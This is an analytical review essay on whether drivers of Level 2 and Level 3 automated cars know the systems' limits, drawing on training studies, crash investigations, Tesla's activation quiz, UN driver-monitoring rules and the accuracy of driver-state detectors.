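Even a driver who knows the system's limits and is looking at the road may not act. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers crashed although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their eyes were on the road. A driver can look straight at a stopped car and wait for the automation to brake. She knows that it sometimes fails, but she still has to decide whether it is failing now, and the car keeps approaching the obstacle while she decides.

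When the car requests a takeover, the driver no longer has to make that decision, but she still has to work out how to respond. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, studied this problem in a simulated Level 3 car. They analysed data from 113 drivers. All had received an explanation of Level 3 and had practised switching the automation on and off. During the main drive, each read text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car followed another at 110 km/h.

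The text stopped, and two seconds later the car in front moved into the left lane, revealing a stationary vehicle. The automated car issued a takeover request eight seconds before it would reach the obstacle. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane. They were visible in the mirror at first, but after three seconds the nearer one was in the driver's blind spot.

Fifty of the 113 drivers crashed, mainly into the first of the faster cars. Most of those who crashed had therefore reacted to the stationary vehicle, which the automation could not handle, and then hit a car they had overlooked or misjudged. Drivers who knew the system's limits would still have had to look in the mirrors to find that car, so this knowledge could have helped only by prompting them to look before the request came.

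They could also have braked. A car at 110 km/h covers 244 metres in eight seconds. It can stop in 117 metres by braking at 4 m/s², as in a minimum risk manoeuvre, so a driver could have waited about four seconds and still stopped short of the obstacle. Of the 63 who avoided a crash, 41 either stopped or slowed greatly before changing lanes behind both cars. A simple rule, such as braking before changing lanes, might help a driver in this situation more than a list of the system's limits.

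Schnebelen and colleagues also gave the drivers nine tests of memory, attention and coordination to see which abilities predicted a safe takeover. Spatial working memory was the strongest predictor. In that test, drivers repeated the order in which squares lit up on a grid. In the final statistical model, drivers who scored one standard deviation higher, or about two squares, had 1.57 times the odds of avoiding a crash, other things being equal. Better hand-eye coordination and more kilometres driven each year also predicted safer takeovers.

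Drivers who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping a planned response were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these people may have concentrated so well on reading that they found it harder to switch back to the road. If so, an ability that seems useful for driving may be a disadvantage for a fallback user who is reading.

The model classified 80 of the 113 drivers correctly, or 71%. Predicting that every driver would avoid a crash would have been right for 63, or 56%. The researchers also chose the best of 32,767 combinations of measures using the same drivers, so the model would probably do worse with new drivers. The difference in working memory between the drivers who crashed and those who did not was modest on its own (p = 0.03) and would not remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

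Nobody measured what these drivers knew about the system's limits, so the experiment cannot show that memory matters more than knowledge. It does suggest that drivers given the same explanation can differ widely in how well they take over. A carmaker that tested only knowledge could rate two buyers as equally prepared even if one was much more likely to crash.

### What could knowledge have changed in Jiangxi?

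At about 4 a.m. on 2 October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 with its Level 2 system switched on hit a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing all three people in the car. The city of Ganzhou's emergency management bureau published its investigation in May 2026.

The lorry had stopped in the left lane because its main fuel tank was empty and its driver did not know how to switch to the other one, according to the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条's *长安启源A07︱启动智驾40秒即插车尾致3死 货柜车司机违泊遭刑事强制* (2026). He put out four warning cones, the furthest no more than 45 metres behind the lorry, although the rules required 150 metres.

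Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026) reports that the driver switched on the assistance system at 3:59:34. His hands were off the wheel from 4:00:00 to 4:00:13, and he touched neither pedal from 4:00:09 to 4:00:14, just before the crash. Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Fatal Highway Crash* (2026) adds that the road was unlit and that neither the driver nor the system braked effectively.

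A driver could have learned of a relevant limit, since Changan says the system may fail to detect obstacles in poor light. *血泊中的智驾迷思*, by the reporter 周 (2026), gives an explanation from Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer in China for the parts maker Valeo. Radar in such systems picks up many stationary objects, such as signs and bridges, and often filters out the ones it cannot identify so that the car does not react to them. A stopped lorry can be filtered out in the same way. At night, the cameras may miss it too if its lights are off and its reflectors are dirty.

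A driver who knew this would have had a good reason to leave the system off on an unlit road, or at least to keep watching. This driver died, so it is impossible to say whether he knew. News reports also differ on the main causes in the official finding. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* lists over-reliance on the system and distraction, while Global Times' *Fatal expressway crash involving assisted-driving system sparks debate over driver responsibility* lists distraction and the stopped lorry.

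The difference matters because over-reliance may come from a false belief that better information could correct, whereas a distracted driver may already know the limit. The log fits both explanations. However, the driver let go of the wheel only 26 seconds after switching the system on, so it is less likely that a long, uneventful stretch of automated driving had lulled him into over-reliance that night. He may still have picked up the habit on earlier drives.

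Knowing the limit might also not have helped if he had looked up only when he reached the cones. At an assumed 100 km/h, a car covers 45 metres in 1.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 90 metres to stop. He would barely have begun to brake before reaching the lorry, although he might have steered around it. With a warning at 150 metres, he could have stopped in time. Knowing the limit would have helped most if it had led him to watch the road from the start, which a Level 2 driver has to do whether or not he knows how radar treats a parked lorry.

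Failures of this kind have involved more than one carmaker. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds.

Another accident on a Jiangxi expressway shows more clearly what the driver needed to know. According to 环球网's *新手图新鲜体验智驾,引发严重追尾!交警:全责* (2026), a Chinese news report, a novice borrowed a friend's two-month-old car and let go of the wheel to try out the automation. The car detected that his hands were off the wheel, slowed down and stopped on the expressway, where a lorry hit it from behind. No one was hurt. If the novice had known that the car would stop, he would have had an obvious reason to keep hold of the wheel.

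## Can instruction before use give drivers lasting knowledge of the limits?

The friend who lent the car to the novice in Jiangxi could have warned him. Most owners rely on a manual for such warnings, but many don't read it. *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) cites a 2002 survey in which 150 of 365 drivers had not read their manual, and the rest had read about half of it on average. On those figures, only about three in ten owners would have read any given page, including the one on roadworks.

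Dealers don't reliably give drivers the information they need. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, describe blind interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston. Many of the salespeople gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems.

### A video and a first drive in Drive Pilot

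The most direct evidence for Level 3 comes from a study of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot on a German motorway. In *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers’ First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025) tested 29 people who had never used conditional automation. They answered a questionnaire about the system before receiving any information, after a short instructional video, and after driving with it.

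The questionnaire, which the researchers have published with their data, measured whether drivers' beliefs about the system were right (accuracy) and how much of the system those beliefs covered (completeness). A driver who knows that Drive Pilot needs dense traffic but has never thought about rain has an accurate but incomplete mental model.

| | Before any information | After the video | After the drive |
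| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | High for core functions, with many misconceptions about limits and operation | Higher | Higher again, in all categories |
| Completeness | Considerable gaps on limits and operation | Higher | Lower, especially for limits the driver had not met |

Each rise in accuracy was statistically significant. After both the video and the drive, drivers' knowledge was still weak for limits that had not come up on the road. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth conclude that such knowledge fades quickly without reinforcement, and recommend combining short training with displays that keep reminding drivers of rare limits.

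The study can't show whether participants lost track of the rule about rain because time had passed or because a smooth drive in dry weather made the rule seem unimportant. Telling these apart would have required another group that watched the video and then waited without driving. The difference matters because a reminder might help drivers who have forgotten the limit but do little for those who have come to think it unimportant after driving without problems.

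Some of the gains could also have another explanation. After the video, participants knew more about certain limits that it had not explicitly covered. They may have inferred these from what they had just learned, but they had also seen the questionnaire before, and its questions about situations such as roadworks could have prompted them to think about those limits. The rise in accuracy after the drive might partly reflect the fall in completeness, if accuracy was based only on the answers given and participants stopped answering when they were unsure.

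### Limits that never come up

Drivers of cars with adaptive cruise control forget in the same way over longer periods. Singer and Jenness describe a 2015 study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people new to the system learned how it worked and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. They tended to forget limits that the training had mentioned but that they never encountered.

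*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on cruise control, contains a similar finding from repeated trials. Drivers began to forget limits they did not encounter, and their situation awareness was already worse by the second trial. Participants who had not been told about the limits learned them on first encountering them, and afterwards did less of their other activity in those situations. They also came to trust and accept the system less, because the failures had surprised them.

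Drivers therefore learn the common limits through experience, with some surprises, and depend on instruction for the rare ones. If a limit comes up on one trip in 50, a driver has an 82% chance of not meeting it in ten trips (0.98¹⁰) and a 36% chance of not meeting it in 50. By then, the driver may have long forgotten what the manual said about it.

Even when a limit does come up, driving doesn't always correct drivers' false beliefs about it. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues had 48 people drive a simulator four times, twice with a Level 3 system and twice with a Level 4 system, which needs no human fallback. All received the same briefing, and only the in-car display differed. Half had a basic display, and half had one that flashed yellow and beeped when the system was having difficulty.

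The Level 3 car wandered in its lane where dirt hid the markings, and followed a motorcycle much too closely. The Level 4 car handled both situations. Participants' mental models were more accurate for Level 4, however often they had driven each system. This would be expected if people tend to assume that an automated car can cope, because that assumption was right only for the Level 4 car. The simulated Level 3 system also fell short of the definition of Level 3, which requires the car to do the whole driving task properly, because it tailgated a motorcycle while its display stayed green.

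### Reading, watching and practising

A video with questions teaches drivers more than a manual does, at least when the test resembles the lesson. Merriman and colleagues paired 96 drivers by age, gender and how far they felt in control of events. Both drivers in each pair read a manual, and one also took an online course on when to activate a Level 4 system. The course was mostly 20 clips of everyday road scenes, 17 of which showed conditions the system could not handle reliably. Drivers answered three questions about each clip and then saw the correct answer.

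The group that took the course improved more on a test that used similar clips. That group had also spent more time on the subject, so the result doesn't show that video is better than an equal amount of reading. Trust in the automation fell in both groups, which suggests that even people who only read the manual learned some of the limits.

In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, the same researchers, Merriman, Revell and Plant, then tested whether the extra knowledge changed what drivers did. Forty-five drivers received either no training, a manual, or the online course plus an acronym for the steps of switching the system on. All then had to decide in a simulator whether road conditions were suitable for using it. Both trained groups made better decisions than the untrained one. Compared with drivers who read the manual, those who took the course understood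 the system better and found the decisions easier, but the two groups performed equally well at activating it.

With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. The result also overstates how well the manual would work in ordinary use, because these participants had to read it. The driver's decision about whether to turn on the automation matters less at Level 3, where the system must prevent activation in unsuitable conditions.

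Singer and Jenness randomly assigned drivers to a quick-start guide, a video or an on-road demonstration with an instructor before they drove a Level 2 system on a motorway for about 35 minutes. Drivers who had the demonstration rated their training the most useful, but they also kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer than the others. They were the least likely to respond promptly when the car unexpectedly handed back control. A demonstration without any failures may mainly teach drivers to expect the system to work.

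The wording of the instruction had a clearer effect. Half of the groups got materials that emphasised what the system could do, and the other half got materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. People who got the first version tended to be more confident in the system and more willing to do something distracting or risky while using it. These differences often persisted after the drive. Drivers were sometimes more confident after the drive than before it that the car could handle a situation, even one beyond the system's limits.

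How a system is introduced can affect how drivers take back control. Singer and Jenness also describe a German simulator experiment on Level 3 automation by Körber and colleagues (2018), in which drivers read material that either encouraged or discouraged trust. Those encouraged to trust the system looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly in a critical takeover and were more likely to crash.

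Practising takeovers adds to the benefit of explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, divided 48 new drivers into three groups of 16. The first learned only how to operate the system. The second also studied crashes, the limits of Level 3, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibilities. The third learned all of this and then practised taking over. In a Level 3 simulator, the second and third groups looked at the road and took over sooner than the first (p < 0.0001). The third group benefited most overall, with smoother steering, a wider visual scan and a lower reported workload.

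This is better evidence that instruction helps at Level 3 than the earlier cruise-control experiment, which selected drivers by what they already knew. But it doesn't show the effect of knowing the limits alone, because the same lessons also told people that they were responsible for responding, and that message may account for much of the benefit. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by DeGuzman and Donmez in which training about the driver's responsibility led to faster takeovers than training about the system's limits. The benefits of practice for steering and visual scanning are also less certain than the gains in speed, because their p-values were 0.03 and 0.049 and the researchers had analysed many measures.

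A supervised course can combine all these methods, but it takes a lot of time and equipment. The programme that Hi-Drive (2025) ran at five European sites lasts at least three and a half hours and includes a classroom, a test track and a public road. The recommended setup is four identical cars and instructors who know their systems well. RACC, the Spanish motoring club that ran one of the courses, called the training effective and scalable, and reported that people were more willing to use the systems afterwards. Greater willingness doesn't show that they knew the systems' limits, however, and such a course would be hard to offer to every buyer.

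The practical sessions cover only Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 is covered only in the classroom, where the curriculum describes the driver as "still responsible in a monitoring role". This is wrong because a Level 3 user does not have to monitor the road. Someone could therefore learn the lesson perfectly and still have a false mental model.

### The quiz that unlocks Tesla's system

At least one manufacturer requires drivers to pass a test before using an automated system. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for use in the Netherlands. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page from Tesla's manual for that market, tells the owner to park, accept a warning, watch a video and take a short quiz. A driver who gives a wrong answer takes the quiz again, and the system stays locked until the driver has finished.

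The quiz has two questions, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*. One asks the driver to pick the image in which the system is active, and the other asks whether the driver is responsible for operating the car safely while the system is on. Neither is about the system's limits, so a driver could answer both correctly and still believe the car can handle any situation.

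Both questions address real mistakes. Mode confusion begins with misreading the display, and more than half of the German panel that Metz and colleagues surveyed took a Level 2 system for Level 3. But hardly anyone will answer "no" when asked in the car whether they are responsible for safety, and the system's name already contains the word "supervised". Nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants would have passed a quiz about responsibility alone, because they knew that they had to pay continuous attention. Yet they differed in how much they trusted the car and in what they were willing to do while it drove.

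Because drivers can retake the quiz after a mistake, it works better as a lesson than as a test. A pass shows that a driver chose the right answers that day, in a parked car, with the video fresh in mind. Participants in the Drive Pilot study were in much the same position just after their video. Their knowledge was most complete then, and it was less complete after one drive. *From Concept to Action* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2024) also distinguishes a driver's general mental model from the one the driver applies on the road, and a quiz in a parked car can test only the first.

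Nobody can tell from experience on Dutch roads so far how much the quiz contributes to safety. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary discussion in June 2026, reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents. That is roughly 600 kilometres per car. The cars also watch the driver's eyes, and there is no matching group whose drivers skipped the quiz.

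Tesla doesn't describe the same procedure everywhere. On its New Zealand page, also called *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the steps for enabling the system are to open a menu and read the user agreements.

### Borrowed cars, other brands and new software

The Next Web (2026) reports that any driver must complete Tesla's tutorial and quiz before first activating the system, whereas InsideEVs refers to owners. The difference matters when someone borrows a car. A car can require the quiz of every driver only if it can tell drivers apart. If it does so by touchscreen profile, a friend using the owner's profile could activate the system without taking the quiz. Rental companies would have a similar problem because their cars can change drivers several times a week.

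Drivers can be wrong about which assistance systems a car has, even if they drive it every day. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers come to believe that their car has a particular system. Many drivers get this wrong. A driver may also wrongly assume that a borrowed car has the same functions as their own, before even considering the limits of those functions.

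Knowledge that is correct for one brand can be wrong for another, even when both systems are Level 2. When Singer and Jenness wrote in 2020, Tesla's Autopilot changed lanes at the press of a button and required the driver to move the wheel from time to time. With Cadillac's Super Cruise, the driver had to change lanes, and a camera checked where the driver was looking. Someone used to Super Cruise could watch the road attentively in a Tesla but keep both hands off the wheel, and so fail to do what the car required.

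Even systems with the same name can have different limits. RDW says that the American and European versions of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) run different software and are not comparable, so an American visitor who rents a Tesla in Amsterdam may be familiar with a different system from the one in the car. Drive Pilot also had different limits in Germany and California.

Software updates can do the same to a driver who never changes cars. When Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany, drivers who remembered the old limit would only have expected the system to hand back control sooner than it did. An update that narrowed the operating conditions would be more dangerous, especially at Level 2. In the experiments on manuals, videos and demonstrations, the system's limits stayed the same after the training, so the results don't measure how well drivers replace an old limit with a new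 one. After such an update, a carmaker could lock the feature until the driver answers a question about what changed. This is easy to do on a touchscreen, whereas requiring a half-day course would be nearly impossible.

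## What can the car check about the driver during the drive?

Tesla's quiz tests the driver once, in a parked car. During the drive, driver monitoring uses sensors to record things like where the driver's eyes point, whether the eyelids are open and whether a hand is on the wheel.

The level of automation determines what the sensors have to detect. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road, so the car checks for inattention. The University of Leeds explains that driver monitoring in hands-off systems identifies inattentive drivers and prompts them to look back at the road. A Level 3 car has to distinguish a driver who is reading, which is allowed, from one who is asleep, although both may have their heads down.

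### From camera to warning

The main sensor is usually a small camera facing the driver, often with near-infrared light so that it also works at night. A switch in the seat belt buckle detects whether the belt is fastened, a pressure sensor detects whether someone is in the seat, and sensors in the steering wheel detect touch or turning force.

*Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, a review of 85 studies by Wu, Nartey and colleagues (2026), divides driver monitoring into five stages. If a driver in a motorway queue bends over a tablet, a camera records her face and software cleans up the images. The software then extracts features such as gaze direction, eyelid closure, head angle and posture. A classifier, often a neural network trained on labelled examples, uses these to assign her a state such as "alert" or "drowsy". In the last stage, the system uses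 that state to decide whether to do nothing, sound a warning or issue a takeover request. Some camera systems feed the images almost directly into the classifier, which shortens the delay.

Researchers can tell little about attention from a single image, so they also summarise gaze over time. A European Commission study defines "percentage road centre" as the share of one minute in which the driver's gaze falls within 8° of the centre of the road. Fifty metres ahead, that area is a circle 14 metres across, about as wide as four motorway lanes. A driver could score 100% without ever looking at the cones on the left. The measure also needs a minute of data, while a driver may have only ten seconds to respond to a takeover request.

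Heart rate and brain activity can reveal more about fatigue, but measuring them often requires electrodes or other equipment that Wu and colleagues doubt buyers would accept. In ordinary driving, erratic steering can reveal distraction without extra equipment, but at Level 3 the car steers, so this signal is missing until the driver takes over.

### Availability and attentiveness in Regulation No. 157

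The United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane keeping distinguishes an available driver, who could respond to a takeover request, from an attentive one, who is looking at the road or the mirrors. The car must check availability whenever the system is on. Attentiveness matters mainly when the driver takes back control.

| Check | What the driver needs to pass | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
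| Presence (paragraph 6.1.2) | To be in the seat with the belt fastened | The car issues a takeover request if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt |
| Availability (paragraph 6.1.3.1) | At least two criteria that have each shown the driver to be available within the last 30 seconds | The car gives a distinctive warning at once, and a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds |
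| Attentiveness (paragraph 6.3.1.1) | At least one of three: gaze primarily on the road ahead, gaze on the rear-view mirrors, or head movement primarily directed towards the driving task | During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is not enough to end the automation |

The regulation's examples of availability criteria are blinking, eye closure, conscious movement of the head or body, and use of a control reserved for the driver. Carmakers may choose others but must justify the number and combination of criteria with evidence. The car must also give the warning when it can monitor fewer than two criteria, which might happen if dark glasses hide the driver's eyes and the car has no other signal to use instead.

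The woman with the tablet passes the availability check because she blinks and shifts in her seat. She fails the attentiveness check, which the regulation allows while the car is driving.

A driver who blinks and moves his head just before falling asleep can count as available for another 30 seconds. The warning may then last 15 seconds before the takeover request, and the minimum risk manoeuvre begins no sooner than ten seconds after that. In this case, the car drives for at least 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it starts to stop. The 30 and 15 seconds are the longest delays the regulation allows, and a carmaker can shorten both. The car is still driving itself during this time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if it meets something it cannot handle.

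The attentiveness check doesn't cover every way of taking over. If the driver steers, the force and duration needed to override the system depend partly on his attentiveness. But the regulation requires no gaze check when he uses the off switch or brakes with a hand on the wheel, so he could take control with his eyes still on a film. This rule also lets a driver who sees danger brake without waiting for a camera to confirm where he is looking.

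A driver can also pass the check without knowing enough to take over safely. Most of the drivers who hit the overtaking car in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment would probably have counted as attentive, because looking at the road ahead is enough to pass, even if the driver never checks the mirrors.

### The gaze criterion in the 2026 regulation

The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026 as No. 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), has a broader gaze criterion. Paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1(b) refers to gaze directed to "the driving task relevant area". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April proposal for guidance that would divide this area into the windscreen, the inside mirror, the two outside mirrors, the left and right windows, and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, the user might need to have looked at only one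 of these zones or at several.

The new criterion covers more places than Regulation No. 157, whose gaze criteria name only the road ahead and the rear-view mirrors. A driver who had looked only at the speedometer might qualify in some situations. But the new criterion could also be stricter, since an authority could expect a driver to have looked both through the windscreen and in the left mirror before taking over. This check would have suited Schnebelen's experiment, where the danger came from behind.

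How strict the criterion is will depend on the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that this was still a draft, which a UN working party was due to consider in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation as a whole relies less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on the carmaker's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring of cars in use. Two carmakers could therefore satisfy the same wording with rather different gaze checks.

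### How accurate are the detectors?

Published accuracy figures for driver monitoring are often above 90%, but they come from very different tasks and settings. The table gives some results from Wu and colleagues' review.

| Task and signals | Setting | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distraction, from images | First version of an image collection | 99.7% |
| Distraction, from images, same method | Second version of the collection | 96.7% |
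| Drowsiness, from brain activity and other body signals | Simulator | 98.6% |
| Mental engagement, from brain, skin and heart signals | Simulator, tested on people left out of the training data | 82% |
| Where the driver is looking, from infrared cameras | Different times of day, with and without glasses | 73.1% to 83.1% |
| Drowsiness, from temperature and seat pressure | Real motorway | 83% |
| Mental workload, from heart and skin signals, video and traffic | Real expressway | 97.8% |

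The two distraction results show how sensitive these figures are to the choice of test images. The fall from 99.70% to 96.65% means that the error rate rose elevenfold, from 0.3% to 3.35%. Some of the other high figures in the review do not measure driver state. One system scored between 98.4% and 99.2% at recognising faces on standard benchmarks, but this is not evidence that it could tell whether a driver was awake.

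The 82% result comes from a more demanding test. The researchers trained the classifier on everyone except one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each participant. A carmaker's classifier also has to work on people whose faces and habits were not in the training data.

The gaze figures matter most for the UN criteria. The infrared system put the driver's gaze in the wrong zone about a sixth to a quarter of the time. A car that only has to tell whether the driver is looking at the road or a tablet should make fewer errors because the task is easier, and it can combine many images before deciding. It would still have trouble with changing light, turned heads and partly covered faces, which Wu and colleagues found to reduce accuracy with all types of camera.

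The expressway result shows that a detector can do well on a real road. But that system used heart and skin sensors as well as cameras, and it classified mental workload, so it isn't evidence that a camera alone could recognise an unavailable driver. The studies differ too much for their figures to show how much accuracy is lost outside the laboratory. Several studies of cameras in less controlled conditions reported no accuracy figure, so the published results may make the technology look better than it is.

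Only 12 of the 85 studies dealt directly with Level 3 automation. Most participants were young and university-educated, so the results are a poor guide to how well a detector would work for older drivers. Wu and colleagues rated 33 studies as having a high risk of bias in how they selected participants.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Overall accuracy can be misleading when the condition to be detected is rare. Suppose drivers are unfit to take over 2% of the time. A detector gives an alarm in 90% of the moments when the driver is unfit (its sensitivity) and no alarm in 95% of the moments when the driver is fit (its specificity). These are invented figures, though not implausible ones. In 10,000 checks, the results would be:

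| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver unfit | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Driver fit | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. The detector rarely flags a fit driver, but drivers are fit so much of the time that false alarms outnumber correct ones. If drivers were unfit 10% of the time, perhaps late at night, two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

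The detector is still useful, because when it gives no alarm, the chance that the driver is unfit falls from 2% to about 0.2%. But its accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the 98% that a device would achieve by never giving an alarm. A carmaker therefore can't judge from accuracy alone how well a detector finds unfit drivers. Of the studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 38 reported accuracy and only 24 reported sensitivity.

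If the car made one such check every 30 seconds, a fit driver would get about six false alarms an hour. Each might only require the driver to look up or move, but an interruption every ten minutes would spoil a film. A driver whose glasses interfere with the camera could get far more false alarms than average.

A carmaker could use two detectors and warn the driver only when both give an alarm. If each had the same accuracy as before and their errors were independent, 87% of the warnings would be right, but the car would miss 19% of the moments when the driver is unfit, instead of 10% with one detector. Regulation No. 157 instead requires a car that monitors exactly two criteria to warn the driver if either fails to confirm availability. With the same two detectors, the car would then miss only 1% of unfit moments, but only about 17% of its warnings would be right. Monitoring more than two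 criteria reduces false alarms, because any two can then confirm that the driver is available. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since sunglasses can hide both gaze and blinking.

### Why an attentive driver may not know the limits

Even a perfect detector of gaze and wakefulness would not show whether a driver knows the automation's limits. Suppose two drivers look up at the same row of cones. One knows that the automation ends at roadworks and is getting ready to take over. The other looks up because the cones are bright orange, then goes back to her book, sure that the car will manage. The camera records the same thing for both until the second driver looks down. Even then, it can't tell whether she is mistaken about the limit or is sensibly waiting for a takeover request.

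Research on driver monitoring mostly doesn't address what drivers know about the automation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that safe takeovers depend partly on how well the driver understands the automation's limits, but their search keywords covered driver state, distraction and drowsiness, and the methods they compare classify conditions such as fatigue, workload and emotion. Unlike a driver's state, which can change within seconds and often has visible signs, a false belief about how the automation handles heavy rain may last for years and have no visible sign until it rains.

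### Could the car infer knowledge from gaze?

The car could also check whether drivers look at the right things. *Method for Determining an Ability to React* (longform.social, 2023), which appears to reproduce a patent text, describes a car that uses its map or sensors to find a relevant object in the driver's field of vision. The car then measures how long or how often the driver looks at the object and compares the result with a minimum. The text concerns the driver's ability to react, but a carmaker might try to infer what drivers know from the same measurements. A driver who regularly looks up before roadworks, for example, may know that the car could hand back control there.

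The evidence from any one glance would be weak. Suppose 80% of drivers who know about the roadworks limit look up at the first cones, and so do 50% of those who don't know. If half of all drivers know, then seeing a driver look up raises the probability that she knows from 50% to 62%:

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62

Each further glance multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. To become 95% sure, the car would need to see her look up at seven sets of roadworks in a row, and one failure to look would cancel out about two glances. If she meets roadworks on one trip in 50, seven encounters would take about 350 trips. The calculation also assumes that the glances are independent, but someone who habitually looks up at anything orange would look up all seven times without knowing about the limit.

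At Level 3, the driver is allowed to keep reading as the car passes the cones, and even one who understands the rules perfectly may do so. If the car counted this against her, it would bring back the duty to watch the road, which Level 3 removes. The method also works only for objects that are on the map or that the sensors have detected, so it cannot cover many silent failures.

In the cruise-control experiment by Hungund and colleagues, even models that included where drivers looked predicted their knowledge poorly, so there is also little reason to expect gaze alone to predict it well.

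### Could it learn from past responses?

A car could also keep a history of how each driver responds to takeover requests, which could help it give slow drivers more time. Drivers differ, and in *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025) report preliminary results from partial automation that favour adapting the car's displays to driver profiles over using the same displays for everyone. In a simulator study that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers used takeover times to classify drivers' ability to respond, with 90.4% accuracy for older drivers.

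Timing the driver's response to a takeover request would not be very useful for finding out what the driver knows about the car's limits, because the request itself tells the driver to take over. Someone who believes that the car can handle any road can still respond to every alarm within three seconds. A slow response is also ambiguous, since the driver may just have been holding a coffee.

Drivers' behaviour before a request is more informative. If a driver often takes over shortly before roadworks, with no alarm, she may be anticipating the limit. She may also distrust the car in general, so the car would have to compare these takeovers with her behaviour in situations it can handle. A driver who takes over before roadworks but leaves the system on in light rain, which the car can handle, is distinguishing between the two. Huang and colleagues used the same reasoning to separate owners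 who knew their cars' functions from those who tended to agree with every statement.

This comparison is the most likely of the proposals here to reveal what a driver knows, but it would work only for limits that come up often and for drivers who happen to be looking at the road. A driver who never takes over early might know all the limits but trust the car to warn her, as a Level 3 car is supposed to do.

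The data recorder that Regulation No. 157 requires could supply part of such a history. It logs each activation, each takeover request with its cause, and how the driver ended the automation. Wu and colleagues cite average takeover times of 3.25 to 3.63 seconds under different driver conditions, a difference too small to show up reliably in time stamps with the required resolution of one second. The recorder also does not log where the driver was looking, so a carmaker would have to store much more than the regulation requires.

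A car can check whether a driver is available by analysing camera images and then discarding them, but to infer what the driver knows, it would need to store months of data on that person's gaze and mistakes. An insurer or a court might want to see this data after a crash, and the regulation leaves access to recorded data and its privacy to national and regional law. Drivers who knew that the car was assessing them could learn to glance up at the right moments, as some people already satisfy simpler sensors without paying attention. In a shared car, the system might attribute the owner's years of experience to a borrower.

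## Can the car show drivers its limits as they come up?

Drivers have less to remember if the car shows them each limit as it comes up. A display could show whether the car or the driver is in control, how long the automation can continue, and why it is about to stop. For example, a driver who didn't know the rule about roadworks could learn it a kilometre before reaching them.

Showing drivers the car's limits as they come up works only if they see and understand the message. Drivers often misunderstand even the simplest message, which is what level of automation is active.

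### Mode confusion on a Swedish motorway

Mode confusion was a problem in aircraft before it was one in cars. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* cites an analysis of 184 aviation accidents that found it to be the most common cause. In cars, offering more levels of automation seems to make it worse. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when they had only Level 2.

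Kim and colleagues then studied 16 people in real traffic. Each drove a modified Volvo XC90 for about 45 minutes on a city motorway near Gothenburg, at up to 80 km/h. They could drive manually or use the car's Level 2 system whenever they liked. When the car offered Level 3, they held down two buttons on the steering wheel, and a driver hidden in the back took control. Level 3 was available for about eight minutes in each direction. The researchers had explained both levels beforehand, including where Level 3 would work.

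Participants used one dashboard on the way out and the other on the way back, in varying order. Interface A showed only the most important information, such as a large picture of a hand on the wheel at Level 2. Interface B was meant to explain more clearly what the system could do and what the driver had to do, but it showed the hand only as a small icon.

| What drivers did | Times with interface A | Times with interface B | Number of drivers |
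| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 outside its operating conditions | 16 | 3 | 4 or 15 |
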